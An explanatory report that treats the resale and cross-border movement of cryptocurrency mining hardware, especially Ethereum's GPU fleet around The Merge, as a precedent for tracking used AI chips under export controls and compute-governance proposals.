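# Cryptocurrency Mining Hardware Flows as a Precedent for AI Chip Resale

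## What is mining hardware, and why compare its resale with that of AI chips?

Mining hardware is computing equipment that earns cryptocurrency by doing calculations. Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, pays new coins to the winner of a guessing contest that restarts about every ten minutes. A worldwide industry of "miners" competes using warehouses full of machines. Ethereum, the second largest cryptocurrency, ran a similar contest until September 2022.

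Three times since 2021, owners of mining hardware have had to move or dispose of very large fleets at short notice: after China banned mining, after Ethereum stopped needing it, and as bitcoin companies began converting their sites for AI. AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, are also valuable, small enough to ship, and eventually replaced. If mining machines spread around the world without anyone recording where they went, used AI chips might too. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on what the hardware can do and who else wants it.

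### How electricity becomes coins

A blockchain is a ledger of payments with copies held on many computers. No bank is in charge, so the network needs another way to decide which payments to add next. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that launched the system, Nakamoto used proof of work, in which the first computer to solve a puzzle by brute force adds the next payments.

A miner gathers waiting payments into a block, adds a reference to the previous block and an arbitrary number, and runs the block's summary through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the output falls below a target, the block joins the chain and the miner collects newly created coins (3.125 bitcoin per block since 2024) plus the payers' fees. If not, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again, since there is no known shortcut. Cambridge Judge Business School's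 *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) likens the process to a lottery in which processing power generates the tickets. Nakamoto compared it to gold mining, with "CPU time and electricity" as the resources used up.

Hash rate is the number of guesses per second that a machine or a whole network makes. A megahash (MH/s) is a million guesses per second, a terahash (TH/s) a trillion and an exahash (EH/s) a million trillion. Nobody meters the network's hash rate, but anyone can work it out. The target fixes N, the average number of guesses that a block needs, and T is the average time between blocks, so

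hash rate ≈ N / T.

Cambridge Judge Business School put N for bitcoin at about 480 sextillion (4.8 × 10²³). Dividing by 600 seconds gives 800 EH/s.

The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or roughly every two weeks, to keep new blocks arriving about every ten minutes. When competitors plug in more machines, the puzzle gets harder and every existing machine earns less bitcoin. In a history of bitcoin hardware, the computer scientist Taylor (2017) calculated that at the growth rates seen up to then, a machine earned more than half of its lifetime bitcoin in its first three months. Growth has since slowed a lot, but the pressure to replace old machines remains.

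Few miners working alone win often enough to pay their bills. Most join a mining pool, which combines the hash rate of many miners and divides the rewards among them. At the end of 2024, four pools coordinated more than three quarters of bitcoin's hash rate, though the pools' members owned the machines.

### Why Ethereum ran on graphics cards and bitcoin did not

Bitcoin's first miners used the ordinary processors in their home computers. In 2010 they switched to GPUs (graphics processing units), which can run many simple calculations side by side. The first bitcoin miner built with an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip designed for a single task, appeared in January 2013. Mining bitcoin on a graphics card soon cost more in electricity than it earned. By Taylor's figures, a $450 graphics card made 675 million guesses per second, while Bitmain's Antminer S9, a $2,100 ASIC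 miner, made 13.5 trillion, which is 20,000 times as many for less than five times the price.

Ethereum's designers wanted to limit the advantage of specialised mining chips. In *The Question of Mining*, co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) named decentralised mining as the design goal furthest from a solution, and sketched a puzzle so general that any chip able to solve it would effectively be an ordinary processor. Ethereum launched with a different puzzle, Ethash, but kept the aim. *Dagger-Hashimoto*, the project's description of an earlier version, states that the benefit from building specialised hardware "should be as small as possible". The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash* specification explains that Ethash relies on memory hardness. Each guess requires data from a large table, so much of the work is fetching that data from memory. Graphics cards already do this well, so a custom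 chip gains far less than it does on bitcoin's puzzle.

*Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) notes that two manufacturers built ASIC miners for Ethereum despite its defence against them. Graphics cards still did most of the mining, and some belonged to people who mined with a few spare cards between other uses.

Proof of stake removed the contest. Under this system, people who want to add blocks lock up a deposit of Ethereum's own coin, ether, and the software picks among them at random. Anyone who cheats loses their deposit. *Proof-of-work (PoW)*, a page on Ethereum's website, describes the change as a swap of computing power for staked coins. Ethereum made the switch, known as The Merge, on 15 September 2022, and another page on the site, *The Merge*, estimates that it cut energy use by about 99.95%. Ethereum miners could not carry on at a thinner margin, as bitcoin miners can after a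 bad month, because the network no longer used mining.

### What a used machine is worth

Taylor gives a simple rule for buying a mining machine. The price P should not exceed what the machine will earn, minus what it costs to run, plus what it will fetch at the end:

P ≤ Σ(Rₜ − Cₜ) + S

where Rₜ is revenue in each period, Cₜ is running cost and S is resale value. For an ASIC miner, S has essentially one source, which is another miner doing the same sum with a different electricity bill.

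An Antminer S9 draws 1,323 watts, or about 32 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $6.35 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and $1.59 at 5 cents. If the machine brings in $3 a day, an owner paying 20 cents loses money by running it, while a buyer paying 5 cents could run it at a profit. Owners therefore have a reason to sell used ASIC miners to buyers with cheaper power, who may well be in another country. The machines also have no use outside mining to support their resale value, so a fall in the bitcoin price makes them worth less to every potential buyer at once.

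The secondary market is the trade in used or surplus hardware after its first sale, and mining firms use it. When Cambridge Judge Business School asked miners what they did with outdated equipment, 75.8% said they repurposed, sold or donated it. Only 31 firms answered, and the question combined all three outcomes, but machines clearly often stay in use after a firm retires them.

Graphics cards can also be sold to people who don't mine. McDonald mentions gaming and machine learning as other uses, and *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a blogger's record of eBay sales, notes that the cards used for mining also play the latest video games. This makes the cards easier to sell but harder to track. A resold ASIC miner goes back to mining, so its guesses show up again in the network's total, whereas a graphics card sold to a gamer doesn't show up in any such total.

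### AI chips, and why governments want to trace them

The best-known AI chip is the H100, a GPU made by the American company Nvidia for data centres. Google's TPU is an ASIC (*AI Model Registries*, 2024), so the term alone does not identify a mining machine. An ASIC miner cannot run AI. A used H100 could go to many kinds of buyer, including companies, universities and cloud providers, but few households could accommodate one of the servers that usually contain it.

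Once such a chip changes hands, it may be re-exported, meaning shipped onward from the country that imported it to another. Re-exports already make it hard to tell from trade statistics where mining machines end up. In *What Drives Crypto Mining*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026) found that about 32% of mainland China's reported exports of these machines went to Hong Kong, which does little mining and mostly re-exports goods. They corrected for this by adding data on Hong Kong's re-exports. For other destinations, they had to treat the first recorded destination as the final one, and they left out second-hand trade.

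A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, where and when. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would apply it to advanced chips by making the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that goes missing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start the record at the factory and log every later transfer between organisations or across borders, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a system to the way states account for nuclear material. Resale is the hard part of all these schemes, because a manufacturer knows its first customer but may not know later buyers.

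Governments want the information partly to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but this achieves little if buyers elsewhere can pass the chips on. The rules also keep changing. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for China and Macau. In May the bureau confirmed that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, even when its subsidiary is in a third country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Nobody knows how many chips had moved while that point was unclear, though Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters source's figure of hundreds of thousands. Governments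 also want to oversee AI development itself. Training the most capable models takes a great many chips, so a government that knows who holds them knows who could attempt it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that producers, sellers and resellers report transfers for this purpose, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar register of chips to check whether countries are keeping their promises.

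US legislation on AI chip exports is close. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). When that article appeared, the bill was one of three chip bills competing for a place in the annual US defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that three export-control bills had won the last approval they needed to be included. The Chip Security Act would cover resale at least abroad, because the House committee text applies to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A sale between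 two firms inside the United States does not appear to trigger the requirement.

### The precedent as three claims

The statement "Mining hardware shows what will happen to used AI chips" is too vague to check. It combines three claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

One claim about mining hardware is that fleets change hands quickly. Testing it requires distinguishing between machines being switched off, sold and put back to use. A sudden fall in hash rate shows that owners switched machines off, but not that they sold them or that anyone else had them running a month later.

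Another is that fleets cross borders easily. Here too, moving machines is different from selling them. A miner can ship its machines abroad and still own them, or sell a whole site with the machines in place. "Easily" also needs a measure, such as the delay, the cost or the share of a fleet that never arrived.

Mining fleets probably leave some record of ownership, since listed companies publish accounts, customs offices log shipments and lenders record their collateral. The most important claim, that they leave none, is more plausible in a narrower form: the records are scattered, and no government could have assembled them in time to follow the machines.

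A blockchain is a public ledger, but it shows the mining fleet's size only as total computing power, or hash rate, and not as a count of machines. Bitcoin's 800 EH/s could come from 8.4 million Antminer S19s at 95 TH/s each, or from 59 million of the older S9s. The blockchain also doesn't show who holds each machine, because Nakamoto designed the network so that participants "do not need to be identified" and can leave and rejoin at will. If a firm in Texas sells a thousand S19s to a buyer in Paraguay, the hash rate dips by about one part in 8,400, too little to notice, and recovers when the buyer plugs them in. Nothing on the blockchain records the sale. Pool operators can see somewhat more, since their members connect from internet addresses, but an address can mislead about a machine's location and does not name its owner.

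There is not even a public total for AI chips, because their use is not recorded on a shared ledger. Any estimate of the fleet has to start with what manufacturers made and sold.

The three episodes against which to test the claims are these:

- 2021: China bans bitcoin mining, and miners there shut down or move their machines.
- 15 September 2022: The Merge ends mining on Ethereum and leaves its graphics cards without that work.
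- Mostly from 2024 on: bitcoin miners turn sites over to AI hosting, supplying power and space for AI chips that a tenant owns, and displace their own ASIC miners.

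## How many graphics cards were mining Ethereum, and who knew where they were?

Nobody counted the graphics cards that mined Ethereum, so the only way to reach a total is to divide the network's hash rate by the hash rate of a typical card. The network's hash rate is easy to estimate, but choosing a figure for the typical card requires judgement, and the usual total of about 20 million cards could be off by several million.

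There is even less evidence about who owned the cards. Mining pools, software firms and manufacturers each had some information. Nvidia was in a lawsuit for eight years over how much it knew.

### Estimating the fleet

Several websites published daily estimates of Ethereum's hash rate, calculated from the puzzle's difficulty. McDonald's study used Etherscan's estimates to work out Ethereum's energy use. Another site, CoinWarz, had published estimates 5 to 8% higher since mid-2019. For a fleet of 20 million cards, that gap amounts to 1 to 1.6 million.

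The number of cards is then

cards ≈ H × (1 − a) / h

where H is the network's hash rate, h is the average card's hash rate, and a is the share of guesses that came from ASIC miners built for Ethereum. Take H as 900 TH/s in September 2022 and leave the ASIC miners out for now. That is 900 million MH/s, so an average of 45 MH/s per card gives 20 million cards. At 30 MH/s the answer is 30 million, and at 60 MH/s it is 15 million.

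The 900 TH/s is a round working figure. McDonald's energy estimates imply a peak of roughly 1,200 TH/s in May 2022, and a lower hashrate by September is plausible. Harper's *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* describes many miners selling their equipment over the summer to get ahead of The Merge, though the evidence is anecdotal.

The speed per card matters more, because cards varied so much. *Green NFTs* (2022), a study of emissions from crypto art, used AMD's RX 590 as its representative card, at 27.31 MH/s. A network of only RX 590s would have needed 33 million cards. The fastest cards ran at about 100 MH/s. In McDonald's data, the median card in a large set of user benchmarks drew 109 watts, and typical efficiency was between 0.38 and 0.48 MH/s per watt, depending on the sample. Multiplying the two gives a rough range of 41 to 52 MH/s, so 45 is a reasonable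 central guess.

In data from Nanopool, a mining pool, McDonald found a cluster of machines running at around 550 MH/s and took them to be six-card rigs. If so, their cards averaged 92 MH/s, and if cards across the whole network had averaged the same, it would have needed fewer than 10 million of them. But rigs with more, slower cards would fit the same data, so the number of cards is still a guess.

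ASICs did some of the network's mining, which lowers the estimated number of graphics cards. One miner had more than 300 of Innosilicon's A10 machines, which ran at a median of 374 MH/s each rather than the advertised 500. Even at that speed, one A10 matched about eight cards running at 45 MH/s. McDonald also found more than 500 machines from the other manufacturer, Linzhi, in Nanopool's data. The ASIC share of the whole network can't be worked out from these counts, so the table shows the number of cards at 900 TH/s for different shares.

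| Average speed per card | No ASIC miners | 10% ASIC share | 20% ASIC share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MH/s | 30 million | 27 million | 24 million |
| 45 MH/s | 20 million | 18 million | 16 million |
| 60 MH/s | 15 million | 13.5 million | 12 million |

### How the published figures compare

*GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* gives a figure of "roughly 20 million GPUs" without a source or method. It also puts the network's electricity use at 23 million megawatt-hours a year, or about 131 watts per card. That is believable for a mining card, so the two numbers are consistent. But one may have been derived from the other by a similar calculation, in which case their agreement is little evidence that either is correct.

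McDonald estimated Ethereum's power use but did not count cards, though a count can be calculated from the study's figures. Power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on 13 May 2022. A card drawing 109 watts requires about 145 watts of generation once McDonald's allowances for power supplies, other components, cooling and grid losses are included. Dividing the peak by 145 watts gives about 23 million cards. McDonald's low and high settings give about 19 million and 25 million, though both assume the same 109 watts per card.

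The 23 million estimate is higher than the blogger's 20 million mainly because it describes May rather than September. McDonald's efficiency figure for the last months of mining implies about 52 MH/s per card, and at that speed a 900 TH/s network needs only 17 million cards. The estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, but they all assume an average card, and nobody had a representative sample to base that assumption on.

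Harper valued the fleet at $7.19 billion, using business data from the mining company Luxor. That is about $360 per card if there were 20 million cards, or $240 if there were 30 million. Both averages are plausible for a mix of new and old cards in a falling market, so the valuation does not show which count is right. Harper also describes the fleet as 30% of the GPU market, based on 2021 data. This figure compares the value of cards that miners had accumulated over several years with the size of a market, so it does not mean that miners owned 30% of the world's graphics cards.

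### Who owned the cards

Listed companies are the easiest owners to find, and they seem to have held very little of the network's computing power. According to McDonald, Hut 8, a Canadian mining company, spent $30 million in 2021 on new cards that totaled 1.6 TH/s, less than 0.2% of a 900 TH/s network. McDonald estimated that the purchase was between 20,000 and 60,000 cards, a threefold range even though the company had disclosed the price and the computing power.

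In late 2021, McDonald looked at about 70,000 active "workers" on Nanopool, the pool's term for individual mining computers. About 31% of them ran below 100 MH/s, which suggests a single card, but together they produced only 3% of the hash rate. Workers above 350 MH/s produced 74%. If the whole network had the same distribution, single-card machines held about 600,000 of 20 million cards, and those above 350 MH/s held about 15 million.

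This is good evidence that purpose-built rigs did most of the mining, but much weaker evidence about who owned them. A thousand rigs show up as a thousand workers whether they belong to one farm or to a thousand enthusiasts. An internet cafe that mined on forty gaming PCs overnight would look like forty hobbyists. Some miners also seem to have used one worker name for many machines, and Nanopool was only one pool.

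There clearly were large private buyers. The most detailed accounts come from former Nvidia employees whom shareholders quoted in their lawsuit against the company. The appeal ruling, *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (Fletcher and Sanchez, 2023), repeats a former account manager's claim that mining businesses in China ordered 50,000 or 100,000 cards at a time in 2016 and 2017. A former employee in Moscow described a retailer selling 2,000 cards to one customer, and estimated that miners were buying half of Nvidia's gaming cards in Russia by early 2018. Nobody tested these claims at trial. The purchases also took place four or five years before The Merge, and the buyers may no longer have owned the cards when it happened.

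### What pools and software firms could see

Pools had the best information about where cards were working. Some wrote the name of the server that received each winning guess into the block, where anyone could read it. A label such as "ethermine-europe-west3" suggests a miner in Western Europe, since miners usually connect to a nearby server. McDonald used these labels to assign 42% of all blocks to a region, and assigned another 48% using what was known about where particular pools operated. The remaining 10% had no known origin.

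A region is much less specific than an address. The pools' mix of customers could also change quickly. After China's wider crackdown on cryptocurrency in September 2021, F2Pool's share of Ethereum's hash rate rose from about 8% to nearly 25%. McDonald suggested that large farms leaving China might explain the increase, but could not tell where they had gone. He listed the United States, Europe, South America and Kazakhstan as possibilities.

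The names that miners gave their machines sometimes revealed the hardware. Of the roughly 200,000 names that McDonald collected from Nanopool each day, about 8,000 contained a clue, such as "3060Ti" for a model of Nvidia card, and a few described a rig's position in a farm. HiveOS, a program for managing mining rigs, published totals by model, and on 15 November 2021, 55% of the cards it managed were Nvidia's. A pool or software firm could have assembled a fairly detailed picture of its own customers' machines, but it would have known those customers only as accounts and would have lost track of a card when its owner unplugged it.

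### What Nvidia knew about its buyers

Nvidia generally sells its graphics chips to partner companies, which build them into cards and distribute them, so it has no automatic record of the final buyer. Borja (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales*, accepts that the company has trouble tracking who buys gaming cards in shops and why, but adds that mining was clearly a common use by 2017.

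In 2014, a collapse in mining had cut demand for cards from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, while miners sold their used ones cheaply. When mining boomed again in 2017, analysts therefore wanted to know how much of Nvidia's growth depended on it. Chief executive Jensen Huang told them in August that a special mining card served "the large majority" of miners' demand, and that small miners bought GeForce gaming cards "here and there". Those words appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026), in which the judge also rebuked the investors suing Nvidia for repeatedly shortening the quotation to make it sound stronger.

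A year later the company acknowledged that many miners had bought gaming cards. In November 2018 it cut its sales forecast, blaming a fall in mining demand that had left too many cards with distributors. Its shares fell 28.5% in two trading days.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) found that Nvidia had information that mining was driving much of the growth in its gaming sales, but left this out of two quarterly reports in its 2018 financial year. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case concerned disclosure to investors, so it did not require Nvidia to identify any miners, but the findings suggest that the company was aware of mining demand.

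Shareholders went further. They argued that Huang had knowingly or recklessly misled them, and needed to show how large the hidden sales were. Their consultants, the Prysm Group, used essentially the same sum as everyone else:

1. Measure the growth in peak hash rate from quarter to quarter on the three most popular coins that people mined with graphics cards.
2. Divide by the speed of a GeForce GTX 1060, Nvidia's cheapest model. This gave 16.9 million cards.
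3. Assign 69% of them to Nvidia, based on market research.
4. Multiply by the card's retail price, less 33% for the shop's margin.

The result was $1.728 billion in sales to miners between May 2017 and July 2018. Nvidia had reported $602 million from its special mining cards in that period. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank with no connection to the investors, estimated $1.95 billion over a period that started three months earlier.

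Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority on appeal, found the two estimates strikingly similar. RBC's estimate of the unreported sales, scaled down from eighteen months to the fifteen that Prysm covered, was $1.125 billion, and Prysm's was $1.126 billion. The match looks less remarkable because Fletcher assumed that the unreported sales were spread evenly over the eighteen months, while Prysm's own figures show sales to miners rising from $299 million in one quarter to $541 million in the next.

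Prysm's count of cards is more doubtful than its revenue figure. Prysm assumed a cheap card, which keeps the revenue estimate low, but cheap cards are also slow, so it takes more of them to produce the same growth in hash rate. McDonald put Ethereum's electricity use in 2018 at 9.9 terawatt-hours, enough to run only about 8 million cards at 145 watts each. Prysm also covered two other coins, which explains some of the difference, and its choice of card may explain much of the rest.

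Critics of the estimate included Judge Sanchez, who dissented from the appeal ruling and objected to the majority's reliance on a third party's "post hoc analysis" (Atkins, 2023, in *Split 9th Circ. Revives Nvidia Investors' $1B Crypto Sales Suit*). The Digital Chamber (2024), a cryptocurrency industry group, told the Supreme Court that the estimate rested on unsupported assumptions. The US government supported the investors and argued that the other evidence, including RBC's report and the fall in Nvidia's revenue, reinforced Prysm's conclusion (Barash, in *Nvidia Investors Backed by US in Supreme Court Crypto Sales Case*).

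That other evidence included a claim by the former account manager in China that Nvidia kept a central database of who was buying its products, both directly from the company and further down the distribution chain. GeForce Experience, a program that came with the cards, allegedly also let Nvidia see when people used the cards for mining. The judges had to treat these claims as true at that stage of the case, and another former employee disowned several statements that the investors had attributed to that employee.

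Even if the account is accurate, Nvidia did not have a chain of custody. A sales database shows where a card first went, and would not normally be updated when the buyer sells it two years later. The software could report only from computers that had it installed, and a farm running dedicated mining software might not have installed it. The company plausibly had a good idea of how many cards miners were buying, in which countries, and through which distributors. That information would have been far better than estimates made by dividing hash rates, but no outsider could use it.

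The courts never established which account was right. The US Supreme Court dismissed Nvidia's appeal in a single sentence, on the ground that it should not have taken the case, which left Fletcher's ruling in place (*NVIDIA Corporation v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB*, 2024). The investors' law firm announced a proposed $290 million settlement on 24 November 2026 (BLB&G's *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*). According to Faisal's *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* (2026), Nvidia denies wrongdoing and says its insurers will pay most of the money, and a judge will consider preliminary approval in February 2027. If the judge approves the settlement, there will be no trial to test the sales database or Prysm's sum.

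### Trying to separate miners from gamers

In May 2017, Nvidia tried to get miners to buy a special mining card, which could have helped it learn more about its buyers. The SEC found that senior managers wanted to capture mining demand while protecting the gaming business from it, according to ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures*. If Prysm was right, the card accounted for only about a third of Nvidia's sales to miners.

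Miners had good reasons to prefer gaming cards. A former product director recalled Huang acknowledging that miners cared only about raw cost, and a gaming card keeps some resale value if mining becomes unprofitable. From January 2018, Nvidia's software licence barred people from using its GeForce gaming cards in data centres, but it made an exception for "blockchain processing", so miners could still use them there.

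In 2021 Nvidia tried again, with a new line of mining-only cards and a limit that roughly halved the Ethereum mining speed of many new gaming cards. The mining-only cards remained a small part of the fleet. McDonald estimates that they supplied about 28 TH/s, or 3% of a 900 TH/s network, based on $526 million in reported sales and the price Hut 8 paid. Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the speed limit from one model, and other developers found ways around it before The Merge. While the limit worked, it also made the fleet harder to count, because an estimate based on the network's hash rate would count a card mining at half speed as half a card.

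## Where did the cards go after Ethereum stopped needing them, and how fast?

Owners of Ethereum mining cards could mine another coin with them, sell them, store them, or scrap them. A few companies also used their cards for AI work. Other coins' blockchains show the moves to those coins almost hour by hour. The sales data are less complete, consisting of auction prices and unit counts, and hardly anybody recorded which cards were stored or scrapped.

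Many owners sold their cards before The Merge on 15 September 2022. Coin prices had been falling since late 2021, and mining was paying less each month.

### Selling before The Merge

In January 2022 the RTX 3080, one of Nvidia's faster gaming cards, sold for an average of $1,613 on eBay, more than twice its official price of $699. The average comes from Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), a monthly series that mixes used cards with new ones resold by scalpers. By June, bitcoin and ether had dropped to their lowest prices since January 2021, and the same card averaged $728. Tom's Hardware reported that more mining firms were shutting down and selling their stock.

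The selling was most visible in China. Liu, in *Crypto Miners Start Dumping GPUs, RTX 3080s Listed for $523*, described a flood of used cards in June on Xianyu, a Chinese resale site similar to eBay. Some miners held livestreamed auctions, where the RTX 3060 Ti, a mid-range card popular for mining, sold for $300 to $350. The $523 in Liu's headline is less reliable, because some sellers posted fake low prices to attract buyers and actually wanted $600 to $750 for an RTX 3080. Liu also suspected that scalpers and internet cafe owners were among the sellers, so the cards in a livestreamed auction did not necessarily come from a mining farm that was closing down. PC Gamer's *Miners are dumping GPUs via livestreamed auctions* found one seller in Australia offering 19 identical AMD cards for the equivalent of $303 each.

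Card owners had plenty of warning. In June an Ethereum developer expected The Merge between August and November, though it had already been delayed several times. Owners who sold early got a better price but gave up the remaining months of mining income.

The network's hash rate gives a rough idea of how many cards left early. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik et al., 2023) puts it at 874 TH/s on 7 September, 18.6% below its peak a few months before. That drop of about 200 TH/s is equivalent to about 4.4 million cards at 45 MH/s each. Some of the lost hash rate had only moved to Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin that split from Ethereum in 2016. Ethereum Classic's hash rate rose 150% from July, according to K33, though from a low base.

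The mining pool f2pool (2022), which mined Ethereum's last proof-of-work block, saw no significant outflow in the final days, since no other coin paid as well. This fits with Harper's anecdotes of miners selling over the summer. Many cards had already left by September, and the miners still running theirs had good reason to continue until the last block.

### The day of the switch

Miners can switch coins by changing a setting in the mining software, without moving the card. HIVE, a listed mining company, used a program that switched its cards to whichever coin paid best at the time, according to CoinDesk's *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* (2022). Other miners rushed to NiceHash, a marketplace for hash rate, for the same kind of switching.

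Kiffer and colleagues measured where the hash rate went. A card makes about twice as many guesses per second on the puzzle used by Ergo, a smaller coin, as on Ethereum's, and about half as many on Ravencoin's. They therefore compared the speeds of twelve popular cards on each puzzle and converted each coin's hash rate to its Ethereum equivalent. To avoid overstating the migration, they used the conversion rate of whichever card gave the lowest result.

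By this measure, twenty other coins gained at least 358 TH/s, or 41% of Ethereum's hash rate. Using the typical card's conversion rate, the share is 48%. Nearly all of it went to five coins, including EthereumPoW, a new copy of Ethereum that could still be mined. The table shows the four largest gainers. Each gain is in TH/s on that coin's own puzzle, so the rows are not comparable.

| Coin | 7 September 2022 | 15 September 2022 | Six to eight weeks later |
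|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 50 | 308 | 125–135 |
| Ergo | 26 | 149 | 47 |
| EthereumPoW | did not exist | 46 | 32 |
| Ravencoin | 3.8 | 18.8 | 13.8 |

The September figures are from Kiffer and colleagues. The later figures are from CoinDesk for Ethereum Classic and from Bit2Me News' *Where has the hashrate of former Ethereum miners gone* for the other three.

At 45 MH/s per card, 358 TH/s would take about 8 million cards. The true number must be lower, because Ethereum Classic also took in most of the ASIC miners built for Ethereum, according to f2pool. These machines inflate the estimate more over time, because they use less electricity per guess and could keep mining Ethereum Classic after graphics cards had become unprofitable there.

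Earnings collapsed within hours. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) reported that day that one tracker's reading of mining rewards had fallen from a 24-hour average of about 58 cents to just over 1 cent on Ethereum Classic, and from $1.77 to about 4 cents on Ravencoin. Those readings were taken at the worst of the rush, but five months later, after many miners had given up, Kiffer and colleagues found that a given amount of mining still earned only about an eighth of what it had on Ethereum.

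### Why the other coins had so little room

As with bitcoin, a coin's daily payout does not grow when more machines join, so each one earns less. Miners with average costs stop making money when the network's hash rate reaches

H = R / (24 × e × p)

where R is the coin's daily payout in dollars, e is the power in kilowatts needed for one unit of hash rate, and p is the price of a kilowatt-hour.

*How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* (Harper and Vera, 2022), written for the website Hashrate Index a week before The Merge, estimated how much of Ethereum's hashrate could move to other coins. It assumed that miners paid 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and that an average machine drew 2.55 watts per MH/s, so electricity cost about 0.37 cents a day for each MH/s. At that cost, Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo could together take on another 139 TH/s, or 16% of Ethereum's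 total. All the other coins in the analysis had room for 0.7 TH/s. The remaining 84% of Ethereum's hashrate would have "nowhere to go".

Harper and Vera's forecast held up well. They calculated that Ethereum Classic could support 282 TH/s if miners paid 3 cents for power, which implies 141 TH/s at 6 cents. By November its hash rate was 125 to 135 TH/s. If we apply Kiffer and colleagues' cautious conversion to the last column of the table, the four coins had gained at least 120 TH/s since before The Merge, or about 14% of Ethereum's old hash rate. On 1 March 2023 the gain was still at least 12% of Ethereum's old hash rate.

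Not all of those miners were making a profit. Kiffer and colleagues found people on forums who mined at a loss because they expected the coins to rise in value, wanted the heat, or believed in the cause. Miners with solar panels or a cold garage may have had costs well below the model's 6 cents. But this group was fairly small, so most of the cards were no longer mining.

### Was there a flood of used cards?

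Prices certainly collapsed, as the eBay averages from Tom's Hardware show.

| Card | January 2022 | June | August | 1–14 September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | $2,609 | $1,098 | $957 | $897 | $812 |
| Nvidia RTX 3080 | $1,613 | $728 | $665 | $609 | $562 |
| Nvidia RTX 3070 | $1,086 | $518 | $463 | $430 | $376 |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti | $923 | $461 | $424 | $390 | $320 |
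| AMD RX 5700 XT | $810 | $314 | $276 | $218 | $177 |

For every card in the table, at least 88% of the price fall between January and October had happened by the first half of September. The Merge cannot have directly caused most of that fall, though people who knew it was coming may have sold early or refused to pay high prices.

The coin crash probably explains most of the fall in card prices. In a paper for *Applied Finance Letters*, Wilson found that resale prices for the most efficient Ethereum mining cards tended to rise and fall with the price of ether. eBay sales of current models fell from about 10,600 in April to 9,000 in May and 8,600 in June, by Tom's Hardware's counts. Sales should have risen if a surge of used cards had been pushing prices down. Falling prices and falling sales together suggest that buyers had disappeared, and miners had been some of the keenest buyers. Coin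 prices don't explain the whole decline, though, because Harper noticed that card prices kept dropping over the summer even when mining income recovered.

Unsold new cards added to the pressure. In August, Nvidia warned of about $1.32 billion in charges, mainly for inventory (statement reproduced by TechPowerUp). Its gaming revenue had fallen 44% in one quarter, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results*, and it was helping its partners cut prices. Nvidia mostly blamed the economy. Finance chief Colette Kress told analysts that the company could not accurately measure how much of the drop came from mining (transcript from MarketBeat). Nvidia had reason to be careful about such statements after the lawsuit over its earlier mining sales, but nobody outside the company had a better figure.

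Sellers in Shanghai also blamed weak demand. *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'* (Cao), published the week after The Merge, quotes a shopkeeper who said the RTX 3080 had fallen from about 8,000 yuan ($1,140) to 5,000 yuan in three months. He or she added that nobody was buying new computers because of the coronavirus. The price fell by more than a third, compared with about a fifth on eBay between June and September, though one shop's prices are a poor basis for comparing countries.

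Nvidia unveiled its next generation of gaming cards, the RTX 40 series, later in September. Tom's Hardware found that much of that month's price drop came shortly after the announcement. Buyers now had a reason to wait, and gamers planning to upgrade had a reason to sell their old cards.

Sales volumes did jump around this time. Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* counted 3,445 current-generation cards sold on eBay between 1 and 14 September, or 246 a day. Subtracting these from the count for the whole month leaves 7,374 for the remaining sixteen days, or 461 a day. If the earlier count was complete, daily sales nearly doubled. This time prices fell while sales rose, as expected if more people were selling. But The Merge and Nvidia's announcement came so close together that we cannot tell from the totals whether the extra cards came from miners selling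 off their equipment or gamers planning to upgrade.

Comparing models helps a little in separating the effect of miners selling from that of a new top-end generation. A new generation should mainly lower the prices of expensive cards such as the RTX 3090, which lost 15% between August and October. The RX 5700 XT, an older card popular with miners, lost 36%, and more than half of that drop came before The Merge. This is probably the clearest sign of miners selling because Ethereum was about to stop paying them. Even here the timing is uncertain, because *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* shows a slight, unexplained rise in eBay card prices just before the switch.

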